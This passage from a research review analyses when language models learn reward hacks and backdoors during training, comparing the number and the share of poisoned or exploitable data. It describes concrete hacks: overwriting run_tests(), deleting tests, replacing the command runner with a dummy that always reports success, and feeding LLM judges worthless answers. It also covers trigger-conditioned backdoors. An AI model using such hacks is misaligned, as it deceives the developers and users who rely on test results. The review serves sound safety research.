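Clarke and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of the number and proportion of bad examples in an experiment with risky financial advice. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of bad advice, with or without 30,000 clean examples of general instructions and answers. In some runs, they added a fixed system prompt to all the bad examples and none of the clean ones, so that the prompt could serve as a trigger. The table shows the range of misaligned answers to general questions over two runs.

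| Trigger in the bad advice | Clean examples | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.0–25.0% | – |
| None | 30,000 | 3.4–6.4% | – |
| Yes | 30,000 | 3.3–5.4% | 49.4–54.2% |

The original model's rate was 4.8%, so diluting the bad advice with clean data apparently removed the broad misbehaviour when the advice had no trigger, even though the number of bad examples stayed the same. With the same amount of clean data, the model still misbehaved in about half of its answers to triggered prompts when the advice had a trigger.

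The trigger in these runs described the model as malicious and evil, which might itself encourage bad answers. But a meaningless tag also worked as a trigger. With 6,000 examples of bad advice and the same clean data, the rate was 38.7% to 43.5% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

Dilution without a trigger may also have worked less well than it appeared. The bad advice was still recognisable by its subject, and the recipe experiments suggest that a subject can act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues averaged their results over several ordinary prompts, so their figures do not show whether misbehaviour remained on questions about finance.

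### A pattern to test in reinforcement learning

These experiments suggest that the share of poisoned data matters most for diffuse damage, where poisoned and clean examples compete to shape the model's response to ordinary inputs, while the count matters most for narrow behaviours tied to a condition that rarely occurs in clean data. Clean data can also teach a model to limit the behaviour to that condition, as it did with the software agent that learned to run its hidden command only when the date fell in 2026.

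Memorisation of particular biographies does not fit this pattern, because it is narrow but still weakens with dilution. If it weakens because of competition from similar clean texts, the effect of dilution depends on what data is added as well as how much.

For the developer with 50 exploitable environments, the pattern implies that the effect of the 9,000 clean ones depends on how easily the model can tell the two kinds apart. Random grading errors spread across all kinds of tasks should behave more like diffuse damage. If the 50 tasks share a file layout or testing tool that the clean tasks lack, the model could learn to cheat only where it sees those features. Tests on ordinary tasks would then show less cheating, even if the model still cheated whenever a new task had the same layout.

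## How an exploitable environment differs from a poisoned document

A poisoned document contains the behaviour it teaches, whereas an exploitable environment reinforces a reward hack only if one of the model's own rollouts uses it. For example, if the grader accepts any patch that deletes the tests, but none of the model's 16 rollouts deletes them, training on those rollouts teaches the model nothing about the flaw.

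*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how much it matters whether a model ever tries the rewarded behaviour, using a task with a legitimate reward. A model had to enter a passcode by pressing coloured buttons in the right order. With one passcode, 60% of its first attempts were correct, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. With another, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. A model would likewise fail to learn an exploit that it never tries.

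A document is the same text each time a model trains on it, but each visit to an environment produces new rollouts, which give the model another chance to find the hack. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on 992 coding problems with a loophole, normally using 16 problems per update. Their runs lasted about 222 updates on average, so each problem came up three or four times.

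The most important difference for dilution is that clean environments can discourage an exploit, whereas ordinary clean text does little to weaken a backdoor because it lacks the trigger. A model that has begun to delete tests may also do so in a clean environment, where this earns no reward. Clean environments can therefore act like the corrective documents that suppressed backdoors, but only if the model tries the exploit in them.

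That depends partly on whether the model can tell the two kinds of environment apart. A backdoor has a trigger by design, but a faulty grader need not come with any cue that the model could detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles, half of which it could pass by rewriting the test. The prompts for the other half stated that changes to the test would be ignored, so the model could learn to cheat on the first half and still learn to solve the puzzles in the second.

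In another task, a much smaller model had to sort lists of numbers, but on half the prompts it could also earn reward by copying the list unsorted. Originally, only the other half, the clean prompts, included an instruction about the output format. When Ward and colleagues removed that instruction, the clean prompts differed only in that their lists began with the largest number. The model did not use this difference, so it tried copying on all the prompts and never learned to sort.

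### Waiting for the first hack

Suppose a hack appears in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts in an exploitable environment, and GRPO samples 16 rollouts per visit. The probability that a group contains at least one hack is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^16 ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6%. On average, the model therefore needs about 63 visits to exploitable environments before the hack first earns a reward. If each update uses 256 tasks, the share of exploitable environments determines how long those visits take:

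| Share of exploitable environments | Visits to them per update | Average wait for the first hack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8 | 5 updates |
| 1% | 2.56 | 25 updates |
| 0.5% | 1.28 | 49 updates |
| 0.1% | 0.256 | 246 updates |

The number of visits needed to discover the hack is the same in every row. Dilution delays the discovery and prevents it only if the run ends first. For the developer with 50 exploitable environments, the hack has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in the 200 visits made over four passes, but only a 27% chance in the 20 visits of a diluted run of fixed length.

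The number of visits a run needs to find the hack can vary greatly. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes that the number of attempts before a first success follows a geometric distribution, like the number of dice rolls before a six. One run may find the hack on its first visit, but being 95% sure of finding it takes 188 visits.

Sampling more rollouts per task shortens the wait. With 64 rollouts instead of 16, about 6.2% of groups contain the hack, and the average wait falls to 16 visits. Deng and colleagues similarly found that using more rollouts per problem could make hacking take over earlier. But they found that hacking did not always take over sooner in models that hacked more often before training, so the time to discovery is only part of the explanation.

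### From the first success to a habit

A single rewarded hack changes the model only slightly. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a model needs before it adopts a rare action. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. Sometimes the lock has changed, and the model must switch to another tool. The researchers controlled how often the models saw such switches before reinforcement learning. Switching is correct in these puzzles, but GRPO would reinforce a rare hack by the same process.

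They used the initial model to calculate how many groups in a run should contain at least one successful switch. If a problem appears r times with N attempts each, and each attempt has a probability q of switching and winning, the problem contributes

r(1 − (1 − q)^N).

In a curve fitted to 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was about 10% when this calculation predicted 10 successful groups, 50% when it predicted about 35, and about 90% when it predicted 80. In most runs, the model learned to switch for either all nine tools tested or none.

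Each repetition of a problem counted as a new opportunity. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each instead of once, the number of runs that learned to switch rose from 1 of 10 to all 10. Repetition also had a larger effect than the formula predicts. With the total number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs succeeded when each problem appeared once, compared with all 10 when each appeared 32 times. A few exploitable environments used often in training could therefore be at least as harmful as many used once.

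In the formula, the number of successful groups also depends heavily on the hack's initial frequency. With 200 visits and 16 rollouts each, a hack that appears in 1 of 1,000 rollouts should produce about 3 successful groups. One that appears in 1 of 100 should produce about 30, close to the 50% point of 35 in the puzzles. Adding clean environments doesn't change either number if the developer keeps to four passes. But the figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and training settings. For example, a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold.

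Real flaws in graders provide similar evidence. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each type of answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the initial model gave it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model began to exploit the judge, it started with the type that had the highest product.

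By that point, the model had been rewarded for such answers between 234 and 804 times. The number of updates this took was almost inversely proportional to the initial rate of rewarded hacks. These results are consistent with a broad threshold in the number of rewarded hacks. The same judge graded every problem in a run, so the experiment did not vary the share of exploitable environments.

Lyu and colleagues also helped the model discover the flaws by first fine-tuning it on examples of the worthless answers, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of them. Without this fine-tuning, the model did not begin to exploit the judge within 300 updates.

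However, a low starting rate offers no lasting protection. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company secretly rewarded a model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the stories at first and in 47.7% after 100 updates. "Copper" was initially 25 times rarer than "forgotten", but took only about four times as long to reach half of the stories. This is probably because growth compounds once the model has found the word, as each increase in the word's frequency leads to more rewarded uses in the next update.

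These calculations start from the hack's initial frequency, but training can also reduce that frequency. When switching was very rare in the puzzles, reinforcement learning reduced its probability by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. Clean environments could make a hack rarer in the same way. If a model tries the hack in 1 of 1,000 rollouts in every environment, one pass through 50 exploitable and 9,950 clean environments gives about 158 groups in which the hack fails and 0.8 in which it succeeds. Whether the hack persists depends on how much those failures affect the model's behaviour in the exploitable environments.

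### When a hack becomes more common

The following calculation is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. It extends a model by Geodesic, a research group, in which an AI repeatedly attempts one task and can do it honestly, hack it or fail. Each update changes the AI's tendency towards one type of attempt by an amount proportional to

p × (reward − average reward),

where p is the probability of that type of attempt. In Geodesic's example, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and hacks always earn 1. If both are equally likely at the start, the AI learns to hack. If hacks are rare enough, it learns to do the task honestly first, but with enough further training it still ends up hacking.

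This resembles natural selection because behaviours that earn more than the average become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe such changes, to a model's internal features during GRPO. The equation accurately accounted for the changes in these features over 20 updates.

Geodesic's model has only one task, so it cannot show the effect of adding clean ones. Now suppose there are k exploitable and C clean environments, and training visits each environment equally often. Honest attempts succeed with probability h_e in the exploitable environments and h_c in the clean ones. The same hack always earns 1 in the exploitable environments and 0 in the clean ones. The model being trained still tries the hack rarely, with the same probability p in every environment.

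Because nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward is about h_e in an exploitable environment and h_c in a clean one. A visit to an exploitable environment therefore pushes the hack up by p(1 − h_e), and a visit to a clean one pushes it down by p·h_c. Let t be the fraction of this downward push that transfers to the exploitable environments. If the model treats all environments alike, t is 1. If failures in the clean ones have no effect on what it does in the others, t is 0. Over one pass, the total push is

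p × (k(1 − h_e) − t·C·h_c).

The hack becomes more common if this is positive, which means that

k/C > t·h_c / (1 − h_e).

Suppose that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time in the developer's 50 exploitable environments and 50% of the time in the clean ones. The upward push is then proportional to 50 × 0.8 = 40, and each clean environment subtracts 0.5t, so the hack becomes rarer only if there are more than 80/t clean environments. The table compares the original set, which has 950 clean environments, with the enlarged one, which has 9,950.

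| Transfer (t) | Clean environments needed | Hack with 950 clean | Hack with 9,950 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 80 | Declines | Declines |
| 0.1 | More than 800 | Declines | Declines |
| 0.02 | More than 4,000 | Grows | Declines |
| 0.005 | More than 16,000 | Grows | Grows |
| 0 | No number is enough | Grows | Grows |

With these success rates, the 9,000 extra environments reverse the outcome only if t is between about 0.8% and 8.4%. The original set already has enough clean environments to suppress the hack if transfer is higher, and even the enlarged set has too few if transfer is lower.

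Transfer also determines whether the share rule or the count rule applies. When t is above zero, whether the hack grows depends on the ratio of exploitable to clean environments, so doubling both numbers changes nothing, as the share rule predicts. When t is zero, the clean environments have no effect and only visits to exploitable ones matter, as the count rule predicts. A backdoor with a rare trigger is close to the zero-transfer case.

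In intermediate cases, dilution slows the hack without stopping it. With t at 0.005, the 9,950 clean environments cancel about 25 of the 40 units of upward push, so the hack still grows, but at well under half the speed per pass.

The sorting experiment provides only a rough check of the condition, because the graders gave partial credit. Half the prompts were clean, so k/C was 1, and the model did not distinguish between clean and exploitable prompts, so t was close to 1. If honest attempts succeed equally often on both kinds, then under the condition copying should spread as long as honest attempts succeed less than half the time. Sorting was hard for such a small model and copying was easy, so the spread of copying fits the prediction.

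The success rates matter as much as the number of environments. If the clean tasks are too hard for the model to ever solve, h_c is zero and a hack earns the same reward on them as every other attempt, so even nine thousand such tasks would do nothing to discourage it. By contrast, a hack has little advantage in exploitable environments that the model usually solves honestly. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. On easy ones, the vulnerable judges already accepted 61% to 67% of responses early in training, so an accepted hack had a much smaller advantage over the average response.

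### A more general condition

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a two-part condition for when hacks make up a growing share of the answers a grader accepts. The first part always favours hacks and becomes stronger as their share rises, because they then contribute more to each update. The second can work for or against them, depending on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely also favour hacks.

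In the simplest case, there is one task, and training can separately adjust the tendencies to give a correct answer, a hack or a rejected answer. The condition then means that hacks grow as a share of accepted answers only if they already make up more than half of them. This is stricter than the condition for hacks to become more common, since honest answers may be increasing even faster. Geodesic likewise found in its model that when two types of attempt earn equal rewards, the one that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other.

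Moya and colleagues stress that their condition applies only to the model's current state and can change during training. The same is true of the simpler condition with k and C.

### Effects missing from the calculation

The most important simplification is probably the assumption that the model tries the hack equally often in every environment. Suppose t is 0.02 and there are 9,950 clean environments. At first, their downward push of 99.5 outweighs the upward push of 40. But the downward push applies in full to the model's behaviour in clean environments and at only 2% strength to its behaviour in exploitable ones, so the model may soon stop trying the hack where it fails. If the model comes to try the hack less than 0.4 times as often in clean environments as in exploitable ones, the upward push becomes the larger of the two and the hack becomes more frequent, so dilution would only have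 delayed it.

The calculation also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division increases the advantage of a success that is rare within its group. In large groups, it would raise the number of clean environments needed from 80/t to about 100/t. If honest attempts succeeded in only 10% of rollouts in the exploitable environments, the division would raise the number from 90/t to about 150/t. Some developers omit the division by using a variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes.

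Honest success rates normally rise during training, which makes dilution more effective. If they reach 80% in the exploitable environments and 90% in the clean ones while the hack is still rare, about 11/t clean environments are enough. When t is 0.02, that is around 560, so the original set would suffice. A hack is therefore most likely to be learned early in training, or in tasks that stay hard. Because the calculation uses average success rates, it also ignores saturated tasks, in which honest attempts all earn the same reward and compete less with the hack.

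Finally, the 50 environments may contain different flaws. If each has its own hack and learning one does not encourage the others, k is 1 for each hack, and suppressing it takes only 1.6/t clean environments. Each hack could also appear in only four visits, instead of 200. Fifty unrelated flaws could therefore be much less dangerous than one flaw in a grader that 50 tasks share.

Hacks can also compete with each other. Once one hack makes up most of a group, the average reward approaches what that hack earns, and only a more reliable hack can still become more common. Lyu and colleagues ran four experiments in which the hack that took over first was not the one the judge accepted most often. In three of them, the hack accepted most often had replaced it by the end of training.

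## Planted exploits in small reinforcement learning runs

Whether a model learns an exploit depends on how often it tries the exploit at the start and on how much reward honest attempts receive. Researchers can study both by planting an exploit in a training run that is small enough to repeat with many variations.

*Countdown-Code* plants an exploit in a number game. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 (83 − 96/6 − 10 works). It can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test that checks the answer. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, and counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the test without solving that puzzle.

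### A few cheating examples before reinforcement learning

The researchers fine-tuned their models on solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They discarded solutions that failed the test but kept all that passed, including those that passed by cheating. About 187 of the remaining 15,599 examples (1.2%) showed cheating. Training made five passes through the data, for a total of about 935 exposures to these examples.

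Reinforcement learning then used GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, again for five passes. The researchers first tried this on eight models without fine-tuning. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at solving the puzzles. They then fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Model | Hacking after reinforcement learning alone | Hacking with fine-tuning first |
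|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 60% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to hack | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-4B | None | Learned to hack, but more slowly |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | Near 0% |

In a final test, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

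The fine-tuned models hardly ever hacked when reinforcement learning began, yet most were hacking noticeably within 100 updates. A rough calculation shows why so few examples could be enough. If a model copied the cheating in 1.2% of its attempts, an update of 32 puzzles with eight attempts each would contain about three hacks, all rewarded. A hundred updates would contain about 300 hacks, even if the rate of hacking did not rise. Lyu and colleagues' model began to exploit its judge after a similar number of rewarded answers.

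The cheating examples also seem to have influenced which hack the models learned. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without seeing any examples, changed the target every time it hacked. On the puzzle with the target 57, Qwen2.5-7B made the test accept any answer, and Qwen2.5-3B changed the target to 175.

Llama-3.1-8B was the only larger model that did not learn to hack the puzzles. The researchers suggest that its architecture or pretraining may be responsible, but they did not test this. The cheating examples still affected it. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the researchers examined solutions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. None of Llama's involved cheating before fine-tuning, but 56% did afterwards and 41% did after reinforcement learning. The researchers caution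 that such percentages are unstable when few solutions fall into this group.

### More cheating or less honest data

The smaller models hacked little after training on data with 1.2% cheating examples, so the researchers tried 5%, 10% and 20%. Hacking then emerged reliably, even at 5%. They conclude that small models need a higher concentration of cheating examples, in contrast to the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found.

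According to the current version of the paper, each of these sets had 2,000 examples, so the number of cheating examples rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400. The researchers never varied the size of the set while keeping the number of cheating examples fixed, so the results don't show whether the count or the share matters. It is unclear where the 400 cheating examples came from, since the original data contained only about 187.

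A comparison with the original set, however, suggests that the number of cheating examples isn't all that matters. Going from 187 cheating examples among 15,599 to 100 among 2,000 nearly halves the count but quadruples the share, and the smaller models hacked more. If only the count mattered, they would have hacked less. An earlier version of the paper describes making the new sets by removing honest examples from the original one, which would have kept the count at 187. Even then, the count alone would not explain the increase in hacking.

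This is weak evidence for the share rule, because the original set also gave the models far more practice at solving puzzles. Better puzzle-solvers have less to gain from hacking during reinforcement learning, so the extra honest examples may have worked by improving the models' skill rather than by making them less likely to copy the cheating.

A likely reason for the difference from Souly and colleagues' results is that the cheating examples had no trigger. Honest and cheating solutions are competing answers to the same kind of prompt, so honest examples directly counteract the cheating, as in the other cases where clean data reduced diffuse damage. Model size is not a convincing explanation, because Souly and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million parameters, while the small models here had about 3 billion.

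In another experiment, the researchers added an inoculation prompt to every training puzzle, stating that the model could override the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then hacked almost every time during training. When the researchers removed the statement for testing, hacking almost disappeared. A hack learned through reinforcement learning can therefore depend on a cue in the prompt, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger.

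### A secret reward for one word

The 187 examples mattered because they gave the models a hack to try. Prime Intellect tested how much the starting frequency matters, using its secret rewards for particular words in forest stories. It trained Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, separately for each word, with 100 updates of 128 stories each.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it at the start | Updates until half the stories contained it |
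|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at update 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe, though the experiment tested nothing rarer than 0.16%. It also describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, but the relationship appears to steepen. The fivefold drop in frequency from "forgotten" to "midnight" added 7 updates, and the next fivefold drop, from "midnight" to "copper", added 27.

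The lowest starting frequencies are probably imprecise. They match one, two and three stories out of 640, so a single extra story in the sample would have doubled the figure for "Tuesday".

At a frequency of 0.16%, "Tuesday" should appear about once every five updates. Most of the 100-update delay must therefore have come after the word first earned a reward, while training was making it common.

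"Tuesday" may also have spread slowly because it does not suit a story about an ancient forest. As it spread, the stories changed in other ways. For example, the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. "Copper" caused almost no such changes, since it fits easily into phrases such as "copper-coloured leaves". Similarly, a hack that requires a different approach to the whole task may spread more slowly than an equally rare one that needs only a small addition.

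### Tasks that compete with the hack

In a second group of runs, Prime Intellect kept the secret word the same and changed the difficulty of the visible task. The model had to write short texts that met conditions such as having exactly five sentences or containing no commas. Its reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score,

where w is the weight of the secret bonus and the hidden score depends on whether the text contains the word "silver".

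| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Updates until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions or nothing | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one condition | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

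"Silver" spread fastest when the model could not do the visible task, and almost as fast when the model could already do it perfectly. It spread most slowly when the model could gradually improve at the task. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since an apparently similar run in another experiment took 64 updates instead of 58. The twofold difference between the fastest and slowest runs is less likely to be due to chance.

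Prime Intellect attributes the pattern to competition between two sources of reward. Reinforcement learning responds only to differences in reward between attempts. If every text gets the same visible score, the secret word is the only source of those differences.

As an invented example, suppose one of eight texts in a GRPO group contains "silver" and earns a bonus of 0.2. If the visible task gives all eight texts the same reward, the text with "silver" gets an advantage of +2.65, and it would get the same advantage with a much smaller bonus. If the visible task instead gives four texts 0.8 and the other four 0.4, the text with "silver" and the same bonus gets an advantage of +1.61 if it is among the better four and −0.13 if it is among the worse four, or about +0.7 on average. Differences in the visible score now determine much of what the model learns.

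The same problem can arise when researchers try to block a hack. In one run, Prime Intellect added the condition that no word could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The model adopted "silver" even more readily. Many common words contain a "v", so the condition made it harder to improve the visible score. The model probably often broke the condition anyway, in which case using "silver" would have lowered its score only slightly.

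Another unexpected result was that "silver" became common sooner when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. With this instruction, it took 41 updates compared with 64 without it for the 1-billion-parameter model, and 53 compared with 66 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals may have increased the use of "silver" more than the "do not" reduced it.

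These results suggest that, for the developer with 50 exploitable environments, the difficulty of the 9,000 clean ones matters as well as their number. Clean tasks that the model always or never solves may do little to counteract the exploit. For unsolvable tasks, this agrees with the growth condition.

Tasks that the model already solves can discourage some hacks but not others. "Silver" could appear in a text that met all the other conditions, so a solved task did nothing to discourage it. But a hack such as deleting the tests replaces the honest solution. If one of eight rollouts tries it in an easy clean environment and the other seven succeed, the hack gets an advantage of −2.65. Easy tasks can therefore strongly discourage this kind of hack, but only while the model still tries it on them.

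Prime Intellect applied its secret bonus to every prompt, and all the reinforcement learning puzzles in *Countdown-Code* were exploitable. Neither study mixed exploitable environments with clean ones, so neither measured the effect of dilution.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that about 200 planted prompts had a similar effect in reinforcement learning regardless of the size of the training set. This supports the view that the number of flawed examples matters more than their proportion, but only for deliberate backdoors, where adding clean examples should help least.

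### Runs in which hacking hardly appeared

Planting exploits does not guarantee that a model will learn to use them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to study hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The exploits ranged from adding a particular comment to altering the inputs that the grader used to calculate the right answers. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit.

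The group mainly trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It tried single and repeated attempts, different mixtures of exploits and various training settings, but could not produce a high rate of hacking unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits. The group tracked hacking by measuring the gap between the reward from the exploitable grader and the reward from a secure one. In one example, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of the gap came from honest solutions with bugs, which some exploitable graders accepted because they had too few tests, rather than from deliberate hacking.

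EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily apply a habit of hacking to new problems. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, the rate was about 25% for GPT-OSS and under 5% for Qwen.

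But the model family cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B hacked most of the puzzles in *Countdown-Code*, and other researchers got the smaller Qwen3-4B to overwrite tests on LeetCode problems. In *Countdown-Code*, the model had seen examples of hacking, and the same trick worked on every puzzle. On EleutherAI's problems, the model had to find a suitable exploit for each type of grader, so learning one exploit helped little with the others.

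Dilution may also have played a part. In a later study with the same types of exploit, EleutherAI explains that each exploitable grader was vulnerable to only one exploit. If the 750 problems were divided evenly among 26 types, each exploit would work on about 29 of them. Although every problem was exploitable, any single exploit would fail on about 96% of them.

If honest attempts succeeded half the time on every problem, the growth condition implies that an exploit would initially become more common only if less than 4% of the discouragement from the other problems transferred. But each problem had a hint about its own exploit, so the models may rarely have tried an exploit on problems where it could not work. Those failures would then have done little to discourage the exploit, and dilution would explain little of the result.

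The exploits may have been too rare. In the later study, GPT-OSS-20B used the intended exploit in about 0.03% of attempts at the start of fine-tuning. If the Qwen models had started at the same rate and made 16 attempts at each of 750 problems, they would have found only three or four exploits per pass, spread over 26 types. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text puzzles, so few successes were rarely enough.

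Early exploits also looked more like accidents than a general strategy. EleutherAI searched the reasoning that preceded them for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At one early stage of fine-tuning, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits followed reasoning with no such words, but by a later stage this had fallen to 16.7%. Rewarding an accidental exploit might reinforce a specific piece of code without teaching the model to look for flaws elsewhere.

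EleutherAI had planned to continue reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS, but the later study used fine-tuning instead, which allowed more experiments and gave more predictable results. The group had also run into software issues with reinforcement learning. It is therefore unclear whether a model that generalises hacking more readily would have learned to exploit the same problems.

Other researchers did get GPT-OSS to hack through reinforcement learning alone. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, on varied exploitable coding environments. They did not teach the models about the hacks beforehand, but used a curriculum that encouraged exploration and changed the mix of environments during training. Both models learned to hack reliably, although Kimi started with a lower tendency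 to hack and was harder to train.

Yudelson and Ivanov designed one group of environments so that no single hack would work in all of them, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, so every test appeared to pass. The hack did not become dominant, but it shows that a model can find one exploit that works across environments with different flaws. Counting each flaw separately would then underestimate how many environments reward the same behaviour.

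Successful demonstrations may also make hacking look easier to learn than it is, because researchers choose conditions that produce it. Ward and colleagues built six small tasks for a 135-million-parameter model, each with both exploitable and clean prompts. They adjusted the conditions until ordinary reinforcement learning led to frequent hacking. The model therefore kept hacking despite the clean prompts partly because of the experiment's design, so the result is weak evidence of how often an accidental mixture of good and bad environments would have the same effect.

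## Whether an exploit learned on some problems spreads to others

Clean environments can discourage a hack in exploitable ones only if the model generalises from its failures in the clean ones. In the growth condition, t is the fraction of this discouragement that transfers. No experiment has measured t directly. Most experiments measure transfer in the other direction, by rewarding a hack on some problems and then checking how often the model tries it on others.

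If a hack spreads easily from problem A to problem B, it should also be easy to discourage on A through failures on B. As in Zhan and colleagues' calculation for backdoors, the effect of one small update on another behaviour depends on the product of two gradients. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the hack's log-probability on A and B. Rewarding the hack on A makes it more likely on B by an amount proportional to g_A · g_B, and discouraging it on B makes it less likely on A in proportion to the same product. However, the product can shrink as the model learns to tell the two problems apart.

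### Overwriting the tests

*Steering RL Training* describes a set of medium and hard LeetCode programming problems with one deliberate loophole. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but not that a function with the same name in the model's answer will replace the real one. The model can therefore pass by writing a run_tests() that accepts anything. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) presents the same environment and a medical one that partly rewards flattery.

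Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts. After 80 to 100 updates, hacks outnumbered correct answers in every run. The researchers then tested the trained models on other problems and renamed run_tests() to one of ten similar names, to check that the models had not just memorised the original name. The models hacked in 79% of attempts, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also overwrote the test function. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of attempts.

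Hacking took over so quickly that the hack seems to have spread between problems during training. Each update used 16 problems with 16 attempts each, so 100 updates made 1,600 visits to problems. Deng and colleagues used 992 problems in their version of this environment. With a set of that size, the model would have seen each problem only once or twice by the time hacking took over, too few times to learn the hack separately on each one. Transfer between problems with the same format is therefore probably high.

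Another experiment in this environment tested a hack that usually failed, with the model unable to tell when it would work. The researchers used a monitor to recognise hacks and cancelled the reward for a correct answer whenever it flagged a hack, but they reversed 10% of its verdicts at random. About one hack in ten therefore still earned the full reward, much as if a tenth of the environments were exploitable and the model treated them all alike. Hacking took over in one of three runs with this monitor and in every run without a monitor.

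This suggests that frequent failures can suppress a hack when t is close to 1, but do not always. There were only three runs, and the reversed verdicts also penalised some honest attempts. As in the growth condition, hacking can still grow if its average reward, after penalties, exceeds the average for all attempts.

Clean problems might be less effective against this hack, because a model can overwrite the tests and still solve the problem. A clean grader would ignore the model's test function and give full reward for the correct solution. In another set of runs, the researchers removed every successful hack from the training updates, but left in correct solutions that also overwrote the tests. Overwriting continued to grow, and the trained models hacked in 0.9% of attempts, compared with about 0% when the researchers penalised hacks instead.

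### Simulating the spread between problems

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking, which they define as the first update in which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They based it on 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite the tests. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and the grader accepted any solution that passed them, so the model could pass by returning the expected answers for those examples.

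SimHack tracks the probabilities that an attempt at each problem will be correct, a hack or something else, without training a language model. Deng and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities by sampling the original model up to 1,024 times per problem. In each simulated update, SimHack draws attempts at the scheduled problems from these probabilities and calculates their advantages, much as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those not scheduled for that update.

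To do this, SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers. For problem i, the list u_i describes how strongly hacks on it affect other problems. For problem j, the list v_j describes how strongly it responds. Leaving aside a term for changes that have already built up, a hack on problem i with advantage a changes the tendency to hack on problem j by an amount proportional to

a × (u_i · v_j).

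Suppose one of 16 attempts at a problem is a hack and only that attempt earns a reward. Its advantage is about +3.87, so it makes hacking more likely on every problem for which the product is positive. Correct answers have their own lists and can also affect hacking on other problems. The short lists avoid the need for a separate number for each pair of the 992 problems, which would take almost a million numbers. Unlike the product of gradients, the formula also allows one problem to affect a second more strongly than the second affects the first.

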